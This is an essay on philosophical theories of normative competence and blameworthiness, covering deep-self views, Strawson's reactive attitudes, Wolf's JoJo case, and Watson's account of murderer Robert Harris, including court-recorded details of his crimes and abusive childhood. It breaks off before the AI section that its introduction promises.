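# Normative Competence and Blame: Wolf's JoJo, Watson's Robert Harris, and AI Models Trained Toward Harmful Goals

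## What it takes to be blameworthy

Normative competence is the ability to recognise moral reasons and to govern one's conduct by them. Philosophers use the idea to explain why it seems inappropriate to blame some wrongdoers, especially those whose upbringing may have damaged this ability. Two cases recur in the literature. The philosopher Susan Wolf invented JoJo, a dictator's son, for a 1987 essay, and Gary Watson discussed Robert Harris, a real murderer, in an essay published the same year. A newer question is whether the same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence, since researchers can now train a language model toward harmful goals and then test what it can still report about right and wrong.

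A person can cause harm without being blameworthy for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the examples of a young child who causes a disaster and an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. Neither is blameworthy, but for different reasons. The child does not yet have the powers that make anyone a responsible agent, while the adult has them all but did not know what the switch would do. A person is blameworthy for an act when she is a fitting target of blame for it. This takes more than a causal link between her and the damage, though philosophers disagree about how much more.

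### Deep-self theories

Philosophers long treated the question of what makes someone blameworthy as part of the problem of free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume reasoned that a person is free when nothing stops her from doing as she chooses, and that determinism doesn't mean she is restrained or threatened. But some constraints seem to be internal. Few people would call a kleptomaniac free, even though he steals because he wants to and nobody forces him.

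In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt looked for the missing element in the way a person's desires are arranged. People want things, and they also want to have, or to be rid of, certain wants. Frankfurt calls these wants about wants second-order desires. One of his examples is a therapist who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to move him to take it. When someone does want a particular desire to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, and he thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person. He calls a creature without them a "wanton". Animals and very small children are wantons, and an adult might be one too, perhaps one who reasons well about how to get what he wants but never cares which of his wants prevails.

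Frankfurt compares two addicts with the same physical addiction, so strong that neither can resist it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always fights it, but loses. The willing addict is delighted with his and would take steps to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict can say that the force moving him is not his own, because he has sided with his desire to abstain. The willing addict cannot say this, since he wants his desire for the drug to move him and takes the drug partly for that reason. He may therefore be morally responsible for taking it, even though he would have taken it anyway. Chandra Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that neither man has control over what he does, so the two should get the same verdict if responsibility is a matter of control. Anyone who thinks the willing addict is more to blame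 is instead judging by whether the act expresses the self.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, accepted Frankfurt's general picture but objected that second-order desires are still just desires. If a craving conflicts with a wish to abstain, a further wish about which should win only adds another desire to the conflict, and a person might be as indifferent to her second-order wishes as a wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt had foreseen a regress of ever higher-order desires and replied that it stops when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, but Watson found that arbitrary. In Watson's account, some motives have a special standing because they come from what the person values. Others don't. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees no value at all in doing so. Watson therefore separates a person's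 valuational system, roughly the principles and ends she would defend in a cool and honest moment, from her motivational system, which is whatever moves her to act. On his view, she acts freely when her values govern what she does.

This gave Watson an answer to Isaiah Berlin, who had asked what reason a determinist could have for blaming ordinary people but not kleptomaniacs. The problem with the kleptomaniac's urge to steal is that it operates independently of his judgement about what is worth doing, and this would still be the problem if the urge arose at random. Watson added that he was only removing one worry about compatibilism, not defending it as such.

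Philosophers call theories of this family deep-self (or real-self) theories, the deep self being the values or higher-order desires with which a person identifies. They appeal to compatibilists because, as August Gorman (2022) explains in *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, they make blameworthiness depend only on the mental states that actually led to the act. It does not matter whether the person could have done otherwise, an ability that determinism seems to take away. Gorman supports this with a type of case that also goes back to Frankfurt. A schemer is ready to activate a chip in a woman's brain that will make her do a certain thing if she does not do it on her own. She does it on her own, so the chip is never activated. The chip does not seem to excuse her, since it played no part in why she acted. Critics dispute whether such cases really rule out every alternative, but Gorman's point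 about explanation does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

If responsibility depends only on the states behind an act, it makes no difference where those states came from, and Frankfurt accepted this. He wrote in a footnote that if another person had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, much as two people who flick separate switches for one light are each fully responsible for its going on. This is harder to accept when the outside influence forms a child's values. Ke Zhang, in *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, counts JoJo as a false positive for deep-self theories, because his evildoing expresses his deep self but his responsibility is open to doubt. Zhang also finds false negatives, such as a woman with a stomach ulcer who resolves to give up spicy food, then weakens and adds a lot of red pepper.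 She acts against her deep self but still seems responsible.

### Strawson: excuses, exemptions and the objective attitude

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1963, usually dated 1962) started from how people respond to one another. A man who treads on someone's hand while trying to help may cause as much pain as a man who does it out of contempt, but the resentment will differ because it responds to the goodwill, ill will or indifference behind the act. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. They also include gratitude, indignation (resentment on another person's behalf) and guilt (the corresponding attitude toward oneself). He thought they all reflect a demand that people show each other some reasonable degree of regard.

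Strawson then asked what makes resentment go away. Some pleas concern the injury, such as "he didn't know", "he was pushed", or "they left him no alternative". Anyone who accepts such a plea still regards the man as an ordinary responsible agent, and concludes only that he didn't have the bad attitude he seemed to have. Philosophers now call these pleas excuses, and they remove or lower blame for one act. Other pleas concern the man himself. He may have been acting under post-hypnotic suggestion, or, in the cases Strawson thought more important, he may be a child, a "hopeless schizophrenic", or someone whose mind others have "systematically perverted". These pleas are called exemptions, and they take the agent out of the range of blame.

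In such cases, the objective attitude replaces blame. Taking it toward a man means seeing him as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. It leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not for resentment or forgiveness, and Strawson observed that one can fight such a man but not quarrel with him. People can also take this attitude toward normal adults for a while, as a relief from the strain of dealing with them. Neal Tognazzini's *The Strains of Involvement* (2015) uses the opening of *King Lear* to illustrate the contrast. Goneril and Regan humour their father because they see him as an infirm old man, while Cordelia still takes him seriously and tells him the truth.

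Strawson included the person who is "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances" among those whom observers tend to see objectively. The other terms in the same sentence, "warped", "deranged" and "compulsive", describe how someone is now, whereas unfortunate formative circumstances lie in the past, and many people who had them grow up as capable of decency as anyone else. Perhaps what exempts the person is the damage a bad childhood left, and the childhood is only evidence of that damage. Or perhaps the childhood counts in its own right. Strawson did not say which he meant, and he was cautious about the size of the effect, which he said holds "at least to some extent".

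P. F. Strawson argued that people exempt a deranged man from blame because he is incapable of ordinary relations with others, not because his behaviour had causes. Determinism, in his view, plays no part in such exemptions, since no general thesis about causes could show that everybody is abnormal.

### Attributability and accountability

Frankfurt and Strawson may have been describing slightly different things. Watson's 1996 paper *Two Faces of Responsibility* distinguishes attributability from accountability. As Neil Levy summarizes the distinction in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable for it if others may fairly sanction her for it.

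Suppose a gifted pianist gives up practising out of laziness and wastes a talent he prizes. Anyone who knows this may think a little less of him, but he has wronged nobody, and it is hard to see who could demand an apology. If he had promised to play at a friend's wedding and been too lazy to turn up, the friend could demand an apology and could fairly resent him. His conduct is attributable to him in both cases, but he is accountable to someone only in the second.

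Watson did not consider attributability less important than accountability, which he called "not necessarily the most important part" of the idea of responsibility (quoted on the blog The Fourth Heaven, 2008). He meant the two as kinds of responsibility, but *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* reports that later writers came to treat them as rival theories. Zhang reads the deep-self theories of Frankfurt and the early Watson as accounts of accountability, and most recent defenders of such theories as claiming only attributability. On that more modest claim, a cruel act can be fully attributable to a man whose parents raised him to be cruel, but whether anyone may fairly hold him to account for it remains an open question.

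### Normative competence

A person's abilities matter to whether he is blameworthy because it seems unfair to sanction someone for failing to meet a demand he had no means of meeting. Strawson says little about which abilities are required. Paul Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, objects that the theory of exemptions needs an account of moral capacity and that Strawson never supplied one. A community's practices can't settle the question either, because a community might wrongly hold juveniles or mentally incompetent adults responsible.

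The usual remedy is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to notice reasons and act on them. In John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version, which Russell sets out, the standard for noticing reasons is stricter than the standard for acting on them. The agent must recognise reasons in some regular pattern, but she need only have acted on them occasionally. Weak-willed people can therefore still be blameworthy, since someone who often ignores good reasons may still have shown that she can follow them. Fischer and Ravizza also require a suitable history, one in which nobody implanted the agent's dispositions or manipulated her into them. Russell objects that they never say what separates manipulation or implantation from an ordinary history in which earlier causes merely determine a person's dispositions. Normal adults also lacked ultimate control over how their dispositions formed.

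Normative competence is the moral part of this capacity. A person could notice every practical consideration, such as danger or advantage, and still miss the moral ones. Seeing moral reasons and acting on them are separate abilities, and either can fail while the other is intact. An unwilling addict who spends his family's rent on the drug may see that he is wronging them and be unable to stop. Someone who cannot see that another person's pain counts against an action may have excellent self-control, but he has no moral judgement to act on.

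However, a failure does not show that the ability is missing. In *Gary Watson*, Michael Smith imagines two people who cause harm in the false belief that they have decisive reason to. The first had the means of discovering the truth but did not use them, while the second lacked the capacity to believe it. Ordinarily, people would hold only the first responsible. Watson had once doubted that this distinction marks a real difference, because there seems to be no psychological explanation of why someone who could have got it right did not. Smith answers that sometimes there is nothing to explain beyond the fact that the person was irrational. He thinks the difference is real because it lies in what would have happened in similar situations. A person with the capacity succeeds in many situations close to the actual one, where she pays a little more attention or uses her imagination. A person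 without it succeeds only in situations much further from the actual one. Competence in this sense is a fact about a whole range of conduct, so a single crime, however bad, is weak evidence about it.

Philosophers also disagree about what seeing a moral reason involves. Russell describes Jack, an intelligent man who can recognise moral norms, follow them and predict what will happen if he breaks them, but who feels nothing when anyone violates them. He compares Jack with Jill, who can identify dangerous things but has never felt fear. Russell argues that Jill understands danger only from the outside, and that Jack's sensitivity to moral considerations is impaired in a similar way, as is his motivation to act on them. R. Jay Wallace's theory requires less of a responsible agent, who needs rational self-control but not the capacity for guilt or resentment. The comparison with Jill only partly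 supports Russell's view, because he allows that other people can get her to avoid danger by means that do not involve fear. A defender of Wallace could similarly say that other people can get Jack to keep his promises by means that do not involve moral feeling.

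## JoJo, the dictator's son

Deep-self theorists knew that upbringing was a problem for them before Wolf wrote about JoJo. In his anthology *Free Will*, Watson (1982) noted that Frankfurt's account helps with compulsive desires but doesn't adequately address where a person's second-order desires came from. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to like the lives it gives them, may want exactly what they want to want. Watson admitted in a footnote that his own theory had the same difficulty. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), Wolf used the invented character JoJo to argue that the theories were incomplete and proposed a way to complete them.

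### The case

JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small, undeveloped country. Because his father is fond of him, JoJo gets a special education and accompanies his father to observe his daily routine. Wolf says it is not surprising that JoJo takes his father as a role model and develops much the same values. As an adult he sends people to prison, to their deaths or to torture chambers "on the basis of whim", as his father did.

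Nobody forces JoJo to do any of this. He acts on his own desires and is glad to have them. When he asks himself, "Do I really want to be this sort of person?", he answers with a resounding "Yes", because this way of life expresses a "crazy sort of power" that is part of his deepest ideal. This distinguishes him from Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose craving moves him against his wishes. JoJo isn't a wanton either, because he has considered what sort of person to be. He may choose his victims on a whim, but he wants to be someone who can have people tortured on a whim. He therefore has second-order volitions behind his cruelty, in Frankfurt's terms, and he values it in Watson's sense.

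Wolf nevertheless thinks it "dubious at best" that JoJo is responsible for his actions. He had no control over his heredity or upbringing, and she finds it unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have avoided becoming as twisted as he is. She expects readers to agree. But *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2010) reports that most students given versions of the case still blamed JoJo to a considerable degree.

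### The argument

Wolf's reasoning has seven steps:

1. According to deep-self theories, a person is responsible for an act whenever his will governs the act and his deep self governs his will.
2. JoJo's will governs his acts, and his deep self governs his will.
3. JoJo does not seem to be responsible for what he does.
4. So deep-self theories leave out something that responsibility requires.
5. The missing requirement cannot be that a person must have created his own deepest self. Nobody has done that, so nobody would be responsible for anything.
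6. JoJo differs from ordinary adults in being unable to recognise right and wrong, which is a failure of sanity.
7. So the missing requirement is sanity.

If JoJo is excused because he did not create himself, everyone is excused. Lack of control over his own character is the first thing most people would mention in his defence, since his father made him what he is, but other people's parents shaped them too. Sider, in the teaching handout *Wolf on Freedom*, quotes Wolf's remark that when she steps back from the values her parents and teachers gave her, the "I" that steps back is itself a product of those parents and teachers. Adding a further self to judge this one doesn't help, because people can only reflect through so many levels, and whatever is at the last level came from somewhere else. It wouldn't help if determinism were false either, since a deepest self that arose by random mutation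 would not be the person's own work.

Wolf avoids this result by arguing that some of what responsibility requires is not a kind of control. She suggests that people may "need simply to be a certain way", whether or not it was in their power to be that way. Sanity is a good example, because people don't ordinarily choose to be sane, and some insane people have complete control of their actions. Someone who wants to be sane wants her beliefs and values to be connected to the world in the right way, rather than more power over herself.

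Wolf's argument that deep-self theories are incomplete is valid, so anyone who wants to keep such a theory unchanged has to say that JoJo is responsible. Her argument that sanity is the missing condition is less secure. She rules out one rival explanation and finds that sanity fits the case, but other explanations are possible. For instance, responsibility might require that nobody has indoctrinated the agent. Ordinary people can meet this requirement without having created themselves, and JoJo's failure to meet it would count in his favour even if he could tell right from wrong.

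### The M'Naghten rule and the sane deep self

Wolf takes her idea of sanity from the criminal law. Garvey's *Agency and Insanity* recounts how, in January 1843, Daniel M'Naghten shot Edmund Drummond, private secretary to the British prime minister Sir Robert Peel, in the back. A jury acquitted M'Naghten on the ground of insanity, and the controversy led senior judges to formulate the test now named after him. In Wolf's paraphrase, a person is sane if he knows what he is doing and knows whether it is right or wrong. A man who strangles his neighbour in the belief that he is squeezing a lemon fails the first condition, and a man who knows he is strangling his neighbour but thinks it is his duty may fail the second.

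Wolf changes the legal rule in several ways. The legal test applies only when the ignorance comes from a disease of the mind, whereas nothing in the story suggests that JoJo is ill. The legal test also concerns what the accused knew about one act at one time, while Wolf's concerns a standing ability. Finally, she treats both halves of the rule as parts of a single idea. A sane person's beliefs respond to the world through accurate perception and sound reasoning, and Wolf thinks a person's values should respond to it in a similar way. She therefore defines sanity as the minimally sufficient ability to recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, both "cognitively and normatively". JoJo has the cognitive ability, since he knows who his prisoners are and what happens to them in the torture chambers, but he can't appreciate that any of this counts against what he does.

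Wolf calls the resulting theory the sane deep-self view. It requires that a responsible agent be able to govern her actions by her desires and her desires by her deep self, and that her deep self be sane. JoJo has both kinds of control, but his deep self is not sane. Wolf thinks the theory also explains why people consider some of those whose societies encouraged them to act badly, such as slaveholders, less than fully responsible.

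The extra condition changes what a person can do about her own character. JoJo can revise himself: if he noticed that he was sometimes too lazy to visit the torture chambers, he could resolve to be more like his father and might succeed. But he can judge himself only by the standard his father gave him, so his revisions will make him better only by luck. A sane person can also correct herself, because she can see that some of her values are mistaken and try to change them. Wolf thinks this is the kind of responsibility for oneself that people can reasonably want. It requires more than the ability to revise oneself, but not the impossible ability to create oneself.

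### The asymmetry

Suppose a woman's parents were kind, taught her to notice when others were suffering, and explained why it mattered, so that she could hardly have turned out cruel. She had no more control over her upbringing than JoJo had over his, but on Wolf's view she is responsible for what she does and he is not. Sider calls this an asymmetry between "good brainwashing" and "bad brainwashing", and thinks JoJo's upbringing deprived him of freedom solely because it was morally incorrect.

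Wolf's condition concerns whether a person's upbringing leaves her able to recognise what is right, and correct teaching does not guarantee this ability. Parents could drill a child in good behaviour so mechanically that she never saw the point of it. The asymmetry arises because the values a person cannot help having may be good or bad. She lacks the ability if her values are bad and she cannot see that they are, but she is using it if her values are good and she holds them because she sees why they are good.

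Wolf argued for an asymmetry in freedom before she applied it to JoJo's case. In *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980), she claimed that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free in the sense that responsibility requires, even if her actions are determined, while someone who does the wrong thing is free only if he could have done otherwise. She reasoned that acting well already involves a kind of determination, since a good person's interests determine what she does and good reasons determine her interests. If nothing in her psychology settled how she acted, her action would not depend on reasons in this way.

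In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf developed this into the Reason View. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, explain how she placed it between two others. She thought deep-self theories, which she now called the Real Self View, required too little, because a person may not be responsible for the self from which she acts. She thought the Autonomy View, on which a person is responsible only if nothing outside her self determines it, required too much. A self that nothing could determine would have to be able to choose on no basis even when it had a good one, and Wolf could not see why anyone would want that ability. According to the Reason View, responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. This is very close to normative competence, and Wolf likewise divides it into an ability of thought, which JoJo lacks, and an ability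 of execution.

One of Wolf's examples in the book is a woman who sees a boy drowning in the sea and jumps in to save him without deliberating. Given her character, she could not have left him to drown, because she understands the situation too well and her moral commitment is too strong. Wolf thinks she deserves praise anyway. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, contrasts this with the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. An ancient author had said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, and Reid objected that, taken literally, this praises Cato's constitution and not Cato. Russell observes that, on Reid's view, Cato no more deserves praise than JoJo deserves blame.

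If responsibility depends on having more than one option, Reid's position is the natural one, because neither Cato nor JoJo had another. Wolf can reply that both halves of her asymmetry follow from a single requirement, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. The woman on the beach proves she has this ability by using it, while JoJo lacks it. Few philosophers have been persuaded. Russell quotes Watson's comment in 2013 that Wolf and Dana Nelkin, who defends a similar theory, were as far as he knew the only people who accepted the asymmetry. Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, has since defended a restricted version, arguing that responsibility for praiseworthy actions cannot generally presuppose that the agent could have acted otherwise.

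Fischer and Ravizza attack the claim about blame with a case like the schemer and the brain chip. Joe has decided to push a child off a pier, and Max has secretly put a device in his brain that will make him do it if he hesitates. Joe pushes the child without hesitating. He could not have done otherwise, and he is plainly to blame. Wolf sometimes makes the more cautious claim that only someone whose psychology determines his bad act escapes blame, and arguably Joe's psychology doesn't determine his. Fischer and Ravizza therefore change the case so that Max plants an irresistible desire in Joe, which would take over if he began to have second thoughts. The desire still has nothing to do with why he pushes the child, and he still seems blameworthy.

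They conclude that the asymmetry is false as Wolf states it, though a narrower version might be true. It would apply only when whatever made the act inevitable also helped produce it. Max's device does nothing, but JoJo's inability to see what is wrong with torture is part of why he tortures people. The case of Joe therefore gives no reason to blame JoJo, though it does suggest that his lack of alternatives is not what excuses him. Russell reports that Fischer and Ravizza later argued that addicts and kleptomaniacs are exempt because their rational powers are damaged, not because they are unable to do otherwise. On that basis, Wolf could be right about JoJo even if her asymmetry is false.

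### Keeping the exemption from spreading

Wolf requires that a blameworthy person could have done the right thing, which raises the old worry about determinism. If determinism means that no one could have acted otherwise, JoJo's exemption would extend to everyone who does wrong.

Wolf answers that the relevant ability is psychological. She describes Rose, a professor who watches television one evening when she should be marking exams. In the story, God wanted a world of people whose psychology leaves their choices open, and the best such world happened to run on strict physical laws, so it is physically impossible for Rose to mark the exams that evening. But nothing in her psychological history, or in the psychological laws that apply to her, prevents her from choosing to. Wolf contrasts her with Tony, the book's counterpart to JoJo, whose background psychologically prevents him from doing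 what is right. She thinks Rose is responsible and Tony is not fully responsible.

Fischer and Ravizza suspect that the example works only because so little is at stake. We would find it much harder to accept that a murderer is to blame if he physically could not do anything but pull the trigger. They also point out that we learn little about freedom in this world from a story about how God might have created some other one.

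As Russell explains, Wallace avoids the problem by requiring only that a wrongdoer have normative competence in general, even if he could not have exercised it on that occasion. Similarly, it is reasonable to expect a professional ballplayer to make an easy catch, even if he drops it. Rose could then be blameworthy because she generally has the power to do what she ought to do, whether or not she could have used it that evening.

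Russell doubts that either theory supports a distinction between Rose and JoJo. People acquire their rational capacities largely in childhood and have little control over the process. When Rose fails to do her duty, the explanation may well also be something she did not control, such as a poor moral education, stress or lack of sleep. Wolf concedes that the ability to do otherwise comes in degrees, and Russell thinks that every wrongdoer could then have an excuse, as JoJo does.

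Such explanations may well reduce Rose's blame, but explaining why she didn't use an ability doesn't show that she lacks it. A tired professor in front of the television probably knows that her students are waiting for their marks, and may even feel guilty. JoJo has no similar thought about his prisoners that he is too tired to act on. Russell's objection is more serious if responsibility must be entirely free of luck, because Rose was lucky in her upbringing. Wolf accepts that sort of luck when she says that people need only be a certain way.

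### Not knowing and being unable to know

JoJo does not know that what he does is wrong. Wolf needs the stronger claim that he cannot know it, and Faraci and Shoemaker argue that she has not shown this. They trace the problem to her use of the M'Naghten rule, where she moves from what a person knows to what he is able to know. Not knowing something doesn't mean being unable to know it. Someone who has never heard Finnish knows none of it but may still be able to learn it. They add that JoJo may even know the difference between right and wrong, in the sense that he understands that some things are to be done and others are not, but is mistaken about which are which.

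The only evidence of incapacity in the story is JoJo's childhood. Perhaps nobody with that childhood could have avoided being cruel at twenty, but JoJo may still be able to learn better at thirty. The sanity condition concerns what he can recognise when he gives his orders, so his childhood shows that he fails it only if it did lasting damage to his ability to recognise it.

When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the case, their students resisted Wolf's verdict because they found it hard to believe that JoJo would be unable to recognise that torture is wrong. The students accepted the verdict, reluctantly, only when their teachers stressed or exaggerated his isolation, for example by putting him on an island with a propagandist press and no links to the outside world. But isolation explains ignorance better than it explains incapacity, since a person with normal abilities could also fail to discover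 something if he never met the evidence for it. JoJo also had some evidence, because he grew up around people his father made suffer.

Wolf's best reply draws on the account of ability in *Freedom Within Reason*, which Russell quotes. To be able to do something, a person must have the necessary capacities, skills and knowledge, and nothing must interfere with his using them. On this account, JoJo could be unable to recognise that torture is wrong even though his brain is normal. He may have missed an experience he needs, or his father's training may make him dismiss every plea before considering it. Some cases of ignorance therefore count as inability. "Insane" is a misleading word for these cases, since someone who lacks only an experience could be cured by having it.

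Faraci and Shoemaker themselves describe JoJo's ignorance as unusually deep. Most people know that it is wrong to treat others with ill will, but they sometimes don't realise that a particular remark or action looks like ill will. When they find out, they apologise or explain. JoJo intends to hurt his victims and doesn't know that this intention is wrong. If someone told him that his prisoners were in agony, he would not take it as an objection. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that merely showing him other values might not correct this kind of ignorance. If nothing he could realistically encounter would correct it, his ignorance seems to differ little from incapacity.

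If something would get JoJo to see what is wrong with torture, then he is able to learn this but would find it very hard. Faraci and Shoemaker propose that the harder it would be, the less blameworthy he is. Wolf also treats ability as a matter of degree, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They disagree mainly about how hard it would be for JoJo to learn this. The story does not settle the question, because we would need to know how he responds in a range of other situations, such as whether he is ever troubled by what happens to someone he likes.

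Faraci and Shoemaker also have a reply if JoJo's ignorance does excuse him. They think a deep-self theory can allow for this without adding a sanity condition, because a person who doesn't realise what his action amounts to has not willed that action. This works well for the woman who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, since she willed only the flipping of the switch. But JoJo knows that he is having people tortured and wants to, so the reply fits him less well, and if his ignorance excuses him, it must do so in some other way.

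In her 1987 essay, Wolf considers a related worry, that her view implies every wrongdoer is insane. If sanity is the ability to appreciate the world for what it is, then each wrong action is some evidence that the agent lacks it. Wolf accepts this, and she thinks that some crimes are so horrendous that only an insane person could commit them. She answers that a sane person can still do wrong by failing to exercise the ability he has. The reply is sound, but her position has the uncomfortable consequence that the worse someone's crimes are, the stronger the evidence for exempting him. Other evidence can outweigh this. For example, a torturer who is ashamed of his work can apparently see what is wrong with it, though JoJo, with his resounding "Yes", shows no sign of shame.

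### Does the view depend on moral facts?

Faraci and Shoemaker also object that the sanity condition is "too strongly realist". Wolf writes as if moral facts exist in the world and a sane person can recognise them much as she recognises tables and chairs. Some philosophers believe this, but others deny that moral facts exist, and still others, such as contractualists, think that people construct morality through agreements that reasonable people could make with one another. Faraci and Shoemaker argue that, on the latter two views, a man's failure to "recognise" that torturing babies is wrong does not show that he lacks a capacity. He may just have grown up without much genuine human contact.

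Wolf devoted the last chapter of her book to this question and argued that she needed only a weak kind of objectivity. Fischer and Ravizza report that she thinks the Reason View conflicts only with positions that deny that any non-arbitrary standard makes some values better than others. Her own position, which she calls Normative Pluralism, is that reason rules out some values without singling out one correct set. Two sane people could disagree about whether to put their careers or their families first. A responsible agent has to be able to appreciate the reasons on each side, but need not find a single right answer.

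A contractualist could also restate the sanity condition in her own terms. If torture is wrong because nobody could reasonably agree to live under rules that permit it, then the relevant ability is to consider what other people could reasonably agree to. JoJo may lack that ability too. Faraci and Shoemaker are right that his failure to use it does not prove he lacks it, but the same is true of ignorance about ordinary facts. Someone who hasn't noticed that it is raining may just not have looked out of the window. So this part of their objection depends on the difference between not knowing and being unable to know, and it would arise whatever moral facts turned out to be.

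Russell draws on Bernard Williams to raise a more difficult version. Some people are fully rational and can function in society, but moral arguments have no effect on them because they appeal to nothing these people already care about. Russell thinks it is a mistake to assume that everyone in the moral community could come to agree about what moral reasons there are, or that any failure to agree is a failure of rationality. If he is right, JoJo may have no defect of reason and may simply not care. To answer this, Wolf would have to show that a person who cannot be brought to care about other people's pain has failed to appreciate something about it. She assumes this in her definition of sanity, but the story of JoJo does not establish it.

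### By whose values?

Even if some values are better than others, someone has to decide who is able to recognise them. JoJo presumably thinks his critics are the ones who fail to see the world as it is. Wolf raises this objection to her own view in the 1987 essay. She asks how "we" can be sure that we are any saner than the people we exempt, and admits that we can judge only with the values and understanding we have developed.

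Wolf offers two reasons for some confidence. People widely agree about these matters, and their outlook lets them get around in the world and satisfy their needs. Neither reason is very strong, because JoJo could say something similar. The people around him presumably share his outlook, and he is extremely successful at getting what he wants. But he can claim agreement only by leaving out his victims. The agreement that supports ordinary morality is better evidence than that of a dictator's court because it includes more of the people who suffer under the shared outlook. It still isn't proof, since whole societies have agreed on things that later generations found appalling.

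Wolf says it would be smug to assume that we see the whole truth, and she expects our own blind spots to become apparent over time. Our fallibility does not refute the sane deep-self view, because a claim about what makes people responsible can be true even if we are bad at telling who meets the condition. Courts, too, have to rely on their own factual beliefs to judge whether a defendant's are deluded. If our descendants decide that we did something terrible and could not have seen that it was wrong, Wolf's theory gives them the same reason to excuse us that it gives us to excuse JoJo.

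In practice, people may be too quick to use the exemption. Calling someone insane in Wolf's sense means adopting something like Strawson's objective attitude toward him, and people may be tempted to do this to anyone whose values are repugnant enough, without finding out whether he could be brought to see things differently. Faraci and Shoemaker think this has happened to JoJo, and that calling him insane is a way to "throw up our hands" before the facts of his case require it.

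## Robert Harris: the crime, the childhood and Watson's argument

Unlike JoJo, whose details Wolf could stipulate, Robert Alton Harris was a real man, and what we know about him comes from courts, reporters and relatives. Watson took the case from Miles Corwin's May 1982 article in the *Los Angeles Times*. He quoted it at length in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987; French translation, Watson 2012) because he thought the argument needed a detailed and realistic example.

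### The murders

In July 1978 Harris was 25 and had been out of prison for less than six months. He and his brother Daniel, 18, were planning to rob a bank in San Diego. According to the Supreme Court of California in *People v. Harris* (1981), they stole a rifle and a pistol from a neighbour's house, practised shooting at trees while running and rolling, and burned eye holes in knitted caps to make masks. On 5 July they went to steal a getaway car. John Mayeski, 15, and Michael Baker, 16, were eating hamburgers in a car parked across the street from the bank. Harris assured Daniel that nobody would get hurt, climbed into the back seat with the pistol and had the boys drive to a fire trail outside the city. Daniel followed in Harris's car.

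Harris told the boys he only needed their car. They offered to wait at the top of the hill, report the car stolen and give the police a misleading description of the thieves, and he agreed. As they walked away, he shot Mayeski in the back and then in the head. He ran after Baker, found him crouching and screaming in the brush, and shot him four times. Then he went back and shot Mayeski twice more.

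At the house afterwards, Harris finished the boys' hamburgers and laughed at Daniel for being too queasy to join him. He amused himself by imagining he was a police officer bringing the news to the boys' families, and he laughed again when Daniel pointed out flesh on the pistol. The brothers robbed the bank later that day, and police quickly arrested them. Craig Agule adds in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers* that one of the arresting officers was Michael Baker's father, who did not yet know that his son was dead.

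Harris confessed several times and gave different reasons. He told a fellow inmate that he had killed the boys because they could identify him, and he told one of his sisters that he did it because he "really wanted to die". At his trial in 1979 he denied the killings and blamed Daniel. After the jury convicted him, he admitted that he had lied and testified that he was sorry, but he still claimed that Daniel had fired first. A deputy at the jail thought he seemed remorseful. But according to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Harris v. Vasquez* (1990), Harris had also told a friend that his lawyer wanted him to say he was sorry.

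### Childhood and custody

Most of what is known about Harris's childhood comes from his sister Barbara, who spoke to Corwin and, like their mother, testified at the sentencing. Harris was born more than two months early, hours after his father kicked his pregnant mother in the stomach and accused her of carrying another man's child. The father was an alcoholic who beat the whole family and was twice convicted of sexually assaulting his daughters. Their mother testified that he denied Robert was his son until Robert was about twenty. When Robert was two and would not eat something, his father knocked him out of his high chair. Barbara testified that the boy went into convulsions and that their father then tried to choke him with a tablecloth.

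Robert's mother came to blame him for her own suffering and later felt guilty that she had never been able to love him. Barbara remembered that when he tried to rub his small hands against his mother's leg or arm, his mother would push him away or hit him, and once she bloodied his nose. He had a learning disability and a speech problem that the family could not afford to treat, and other children teased him. Barbara thought he was the most sensitive of the nine children. He loved animals, and when he was ten he cried and cried over the death of Bambi's mother.

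When Harris was 14, his mother moved away with his siblings and left him behind. He stole a car and was sent to a federal youth detention centre, where he was one of the youngest inmates. He was raped several times and twice cut his wrists. Escapes and a parole violation kept him in custody for more than four years, and by the time he got out at 19, everyone in the family knew he needed psychiatric help. He had begun to torture cats and dogs, and he once stabbed a pig more than a thousand times.

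In 1975 Harris beat James Wheeler to death. He said he had been protecting Wheeler's wife, but Harris's former wife and niece testified that he had attacked Wheeler without provocation while pretending to teach him self-defence. He pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. While in jail awaiting trial for the murders of Mayeski and Baker, he hid a sharpened piece of metal in his cell and took part in sexual assaults on another prisoner. Some inmates on death row promised money for sweets and drinks for a party on the day he died.

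The other children grew up with the same father. Barbara thought he had damaged all of them, but she said most had managed to live fairly normal lives. She thought Robert had been too young, and the violence had gone on too long, for him to recover.

### What the psychiatric record establishes

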